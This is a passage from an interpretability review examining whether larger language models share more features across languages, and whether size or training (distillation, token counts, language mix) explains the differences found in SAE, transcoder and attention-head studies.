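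This supports the worry that labels overstate monosemanticity. A label can describe a feature's strongest activations well and its other activations badly. Llama Scope's estimate that 10% of features are uninterpretable also rests on the strongest examples, so it is more likely to be too low than too high. The check is limited because Karne was the only judge and knew which layer and alphabet each case came from. He also looked only at misses, where bad labels may be more common. The 58% comes from only 60 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 70%.

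The controls with unrelated sentences support the same conclusion. The content features were active on an unrelated English sentence about 22% of the time at layer 16 and about 5% at layer 53. Some of this activity is expected, since nearly a third of the sentences were about travel and two "unrelated" ones could easily share a broad topic.

Karne repeated the label test on Gemma 3 1B and 12B, with labels from Gemini Flash Lite and with 16k dictionaries of similar L0. This does hold the protocol fixed across sizes. These are the miss rates, with the figures for English paraphrases first and for Serbian second:

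| Relative depth | 1B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9%, 14% | 16%, 23% | 14%, 20% |
| 50% | 15%, 36% | 12%, 20% | 10%, 22% |
| 65% | 7%, 37% | 9%, 26% | 8%, 22% |
| 85% | 6%, 54% | 10%, 33% | 8%, 26% |

Karne presents the results as evidence that the failure occurs at every size. In the same results, the 1B model's features missed Serbian most often at three of the four depths. The contrast is clearest at 85% depth, where the plausible range for the miss rate is 43% to 67% for the 1B model and 30% to 36% for the 12B model. The 12B and 27B models are much closer to each other. Within English, there is no consistent change with size.

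The larger models' content features therefore seem to cover Serbian, a less common language, better, and so to be shared more between languages. This could be because a bigger model has more room to learn Serbian. It could also be an effect of the dictionaries, since a 16k SAE may merge more of the 27B model's concepts into broad features, which miss fewer cases.

The table does not show whether the larger models' features are more monosemantic, because a feature active on every sentence would never miss one but would have no specific meaning. To test monosemanticity, Karne's manual check would have to cover hits as well as misses at each size, with judges who do not know which model a feature comes from.

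## Is model size the cause of the differences that are found?

Gemma 3 1B missed Serbian more often than the larger Gemma 3 models, and Anthropic's small model shared fewer features between languages than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Size may not be the cause of either difference, because developers rarely change only the number of parameters within a model family. A small model may be trained on less text or a different mix of languages, and it may learn partly from a larger model in the family. Studies that change the training at a fixed size find that training alone affects how much languages share, while studies that vary the size find no consistent trend.

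### How members of a family differ

According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), the smallest Llama models, 1B and 3B, were made from Llama 3.1 8B rather than trained from scratch. Meta pruned the 8B model, removing parts of the network and adjusting the remaining weights, and then used distillation to recover the lost performance. In distillation, a model learns to predict the token that actually came next, as in ordinary training, and also to match the scores that a larger "teacher" gives to every possible next token. The teachers were the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1.

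The table compares these two models with a pair that Abir Harrasse and colleagues trained for *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. Llama's token count and languages come from Meta's model card, *Llama 3.2 1B* (2024).

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Languages | How the developers made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.23 billion | up to 9 trillion | 8 officially supported, more in the training text | pruned from Llama 3.1 8B, then distilled |
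| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.21 billion | up to 9 trillion | the same | pruned from Llama 3.1 8B, then distilled |
| Harrasse and colleagues, 4 layers | 69 million | 1.4 billion | English, German, French, Arabic, Chinese | from scratch, on simple stories |
| Harrasse and colleagues, 12 layers | 178 million | 3.6 billion | the same five | from scratch, on web text |

Comparing the two Llama models would hold most of the training fixed because their training histories are nearly identical. However, both were pruned from the same 8B network, so differences between them might show how much of that network survives pruning rather than how a network of each size organizes concepts when trained from scratch. Llama 3.2 1B may also have inherited shared features that a network of its size would never have developed on its own. The counts of shared and language-specific features that Andrylie and colleagues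 published for that model are therefore weak evidence about small models in general.

Distillation probably makes a small model resemble its teacher, which would hide an effect of size. It is harder to predict whether distillation raises or lowers the number of features shared between languages. The teacher's scores carry more information than a single correct token, so the small model may learn the links between languages sooner. But the scores are still for words in particular languages, and the small model could match them using separate features for each language.

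A shortage of training text in some languages could lower feature sharing between languages, as it might have for Chinese in Anthropic's smaller model. It could also raise sharing, because a small model trained on little French might handle French with the features it learned from English instead of building separate ones.

The same checks apply to Gemma and can start with Google's reports on the two families, *Gemma 2* (2024) and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*. If Google trained Gemma 3 1B on less Serbian text than the 27B model, that alone might explain why the small model's features missed Serbian sentences more often.

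### Two opposing predictions

The compression account predicts that smaller models share more features across languages, because limited space forces a network to find common representations. Suppose a model has to represent 10,000 concepts in five languages. A separate feature for each concept in each language would take 50,000 features, while one shared set would take 10,000. A network with room for 20,000 features must share at least 7,500 of the concepts, while one with room for 60,000 does not have to share any.

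The opposite prediction is that larger models share more features because they generalize better. Sharing helps even when a model has room for separate features, because what it learns about dogs from English text then also helps it with French. A larger model may be better at finding features that can be shared.

The compression account does not always predict more sharing in small models, either. If the larger network in the example also learns three times as many concepts, it needs 150,000 features to keep them all separate. It has room for 60,000, so it must share at least 22,500 of its 30,000 concepts, or three quarters, the same proportion as the small network. Sharing should fall with size only if the network grows faster than the amount it has to learn, which depends on the training text.

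### Sharing grows during training

In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) looked for signs of compression in three multilingual models during training. Two were from BLOOM, an open model family with published checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), and had 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters. The researchers trained the third themselves, a 257-million-parameter model, on 16 languages.

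They studied neurons rather than SAE features. For the smaller BLOOM model, they chose 200 word meanings, such as "earthquake" and "joy", and collected English Wikipedia sentences with and without each one. They machine-translated the sentences into the model's other languages, then ranked the neurons in each language by how well their activity separated sentences with the meaning from sentences without it. If the top neurons for "earthquake" are the same in Spanish and Chinese, the two languages share part of the model's representation of earthquakes.

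After 1,000 training steps, the neuron rankings for a concept in different languages had little in common. They became much more alike by step 100,000 and then barely changed up to step 400,000. At the end, any two languages shared about a sixth of their top 500 neurons for a concept, compared with a few percent at most by chance. The overlap was highest in the middle layers.

The researchers also trained a classifier to recognize the language of a text from the activations at each layer. Early in the model's training, the classifier did well at every layer. By the end, its accuracy had dropped to 57% at the first layer, and it was weak again in the middle layers but recovered towards the output.

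One test steered the model by fixing the top 500 neurons for a concept in Spanish at their typical values for that concept, then letting the model write without a prompt. At training step 10,000, the earthquake neurons produced Spanish text about earthquakes. At step 400,000, they produced mostly English text about earthquakes. The neurons had come to represent the concept, and the output language was determined separately. The output favored languages that were common in training, and neurons identified from Swahili text produced little Swahili at any checkpoint.

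These results fit the compression account, but they don't test its central claim. Each model's size stayed fixed while sharing grew, so sharing could have grown because the network was running out of capacity or simply because it was learning more. A direct test would vary the capacity. The larger BLOOM model has 13 times as many parameters as the smaller one and should have less need to share, yet Riemenschneider and Frank report the same trends in both and no drop in sharing. They cite Dufter and Schütze (2020), which found that too many parameters may make a model less multilingual, but that work studied BERT, a much older kind of model.

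The result shows that the amount of training affects sharing, and *Crosscoding Through Time* found the same in another BLOOM model. If a developer trains its small models on fewer tokens, they may share less for that reason, and the difference will look like an effect of size.

### The same size with different languages

Harrasse and colleagues varied the mix of languages instead. They trained four copies of the 12-layer model in the table, with English making up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text and the other four languages splitting the rest equally. All four used the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), which the team had trained on equal amounts of each language. The team fitted cross-layer transcoders with 24,576 features per layer to each model, so neither model size nor dictionary width could explain any differences.

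They gave each feature a multilingual score based on how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages:

$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

Here *p*<sub>l</sub>(*f*) is the fraction of texts activating feature *f* that are in language *l*. A feature active only on French scores 0, one equally active on only French and German scores 0.43, and one equally active on all five languages scores 1.

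In all four models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the output. A fifth model, trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese and no English, had the same curve, which peaked at layers 5 and 6. So a model does not need English as a common reference point to develop shared features.

The mix of training languages did seem to affect how much particular languages had in common. The team took the features most associated with each language and measured how many were also on another language's list. With 20% English, the other four languages shared about 77% of these features with English and about 89% with each other. With 90% English, the overlap with English rose to about 84%, almost the same as the other languages' overlap with each other. The team concluded that training on more English makes the other languages share more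 with it.

I would not put much weight on these percentages. A feature went on a language's list if it was active on at least 3% of tokens and at least half of the texts that activated it were in that language. By that definition, a feature can be on two lists only if exactly half of its texts are in each language, so the overlap should be close to zero. The percentages must measure something else. It is also odd that, in the model with 90% English, Chinese and Arabic shared more (86.6%) than French and German (78.1%), which are related languages with the same alphabet.

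Harrasse and colleagues found clearer evidence by asking the models a single question, the opposite of "men", in each language. In the model trained on 90% English, the Arabic prompt did not activate a group of features for men and women that most of the other languages used. The Arabic prompt did activate the group once English was down to 50% of the training data, and artificially activating it corrected wrong answers. Two models of the same size can therefore differ in whether Arabic activates shared features, because one was trained on more Arabic.

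In the 4-layer model, multilingual scores were about the same in every layer instead of rising and then falling. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the rise and fall may emerge only above a minimum model size. That is possible, but their two models also differ in depth and in the kind of text and number of tokens they were trained on. Four layers may be too few for separate stages of reading a language, working with its meaning and choosing words.

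### Verb endings at several sizes

The most direct test of size in this group did not use features. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models use the same attention heads (the parallel units within a layer's attention block) to make verbs agree with their subjects in different languages. Spanish has *hablo* (I speak) and *habla* (he speaks), English changes only the "he" form, and Swedish uses *talar* for everyone.

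They ran a model on two prompts that differed only in the subject, such as "I" and "he", then copied the output of one head from the "he" run into the "I" run and measured how far the model's prediction shifted towards the "he" form. Repeating this for every head gave a map of the ones responsible, and they correlated these maps for pairs of languages within each model. The average correlation was 0.59 among languages that change their verb endings, and much lower between these languages and those that don't, like Swedish. The English maps were more similar to those of the first group when the subject was "he" than when it was "I" or "we".

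For the question of size, they compared ten models from three families, using 16 languages:

| Family | Sizes compared |
|---|---|
| BLOOM | 560M, 1.1B, 1.7B, 3B, 7.1B |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B |
| Qwen2 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |

Similarity between languages rose with model size in some families but flattened or changed only slightly in others. Accuracy did not explain the differences either, since models and languages with similar accuracy could differ noticeably in how much they shared. However, when Gidi and colleagues followed BLOOM 1.7B through training, similarity generally increased.

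The comparison between sizes includes only prompts that the model answered correctly, which removes the cases where a small model struggles most and may make it look more like a large one. Larger models also tend to have more attention heads, so the same job could be spread out differently without being any more or less shared. Even a clear trend here would be weak evidence about abstract concepts, because a shared way of copying the subject's person and number is different from a shared idea of a dog.

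### Alphabets

Training text also determines which alphabets a model sees for each language. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in two sizes of Llama and two of Gemma 2. They identified neurons and SAE features that responded mainly to one language, then converted the same sentences to Latin letters and repeated the search.

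The two searches found mostly different neurons and features. The overlap between them was about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.25 in Llama 3 8B. Shuffling the words in each sentence, which ruins the grammar but keeps the alphabet, left an overlap of about 0.60. The larger models were much better at understanding the converted text, as these scores for translating it into English show (a perfect match with the reference translation would score about 1):

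| Language, in Latin letters | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Korean | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that models of every size represent two alphabets separately, even when they can process both well. That is a fair conclusion, but the overlap between alphabets in Llama more than doubled from the smaller model to the larger, as we would expect if larger models were more abstract. The 1B model was derived from a closely related 8B model by pruning and distillation, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from size.

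In contrast to this low overlap, Karne found that Serbian sentences in Cyrillic and Latin letters share most of their active features. The results probably differ because the two studies looked at different features. Verma and colleagues kept only those that respond mainly to one language, which are the most likely to track its letters. Karne counted every feature active at the end of a sentence, including those for the sentence's content. Models are also trained on plenty of Serbian in both alphabets but much less Russian in Latin letters. A study that compares model sizes using English and Chinese could therefore reach a different conclusion from one using English and French, depending on which features it counts.

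One of their interventions shows how comparing perplexity across model sizes can mislead. They took the neurons that responded to Hindi only when it was written in its own script and replaced their activity with the average for English text. The 1B model then often switched from Hindi to fluent English. English is easier to predict, so perplexity on Hindi fell to about a third of its normal value, which looks like an improvement. In the 8B model, perplexity rose almost eightfold, which the researchers attribute to the model sometimes switching to other languages, such as Bengali. The neurons helped keep both models writing in Hindi, even though replacing their activity had opposite effects on perplexity.

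### What remains for size

Size could still matter in two ways. More parameters could directly change how a network stores concepts, as in the compression account. Or a larger model could learn more from the same text, and share more features across languages because it knows French better. The difference may not matter to someone choosing between two finished models, but it is essential to the claim that size itself makes features more abstract, because in the second case a small model with more or better training might catch up.

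None of the evidence here isolates the direct effect of model size. Gidi and colleagues' study comes closest, comparing five sizes of BLOOM, but it covers only one grammatical task. The effects of training are better established. Several studies found that sharing increases as a model of fixed size trains, and the mix of languages affected whether Arabic could use a shared concept. I think it is more likely than not that some of the differences between published models of different sizes come from their training.

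Researchers could separate the effect of capacity from that of better learning by training several sizes from scratch on the same text, without distillation, and saving checkpoints. They could compare the models after equal amounts of text, and again at checkpoints where they predict French equally well. If the larger model shared more features across languages in the first comparison but not in the second, better learning would explain the gap. If it still shared more when both predicted French equally well, capacity would be the more likely cause. BLOOM offers checkpoints for at least three sizes (560M, 1.7B and 7.1B), so a first version of this test would only require training matched SAEs on them.
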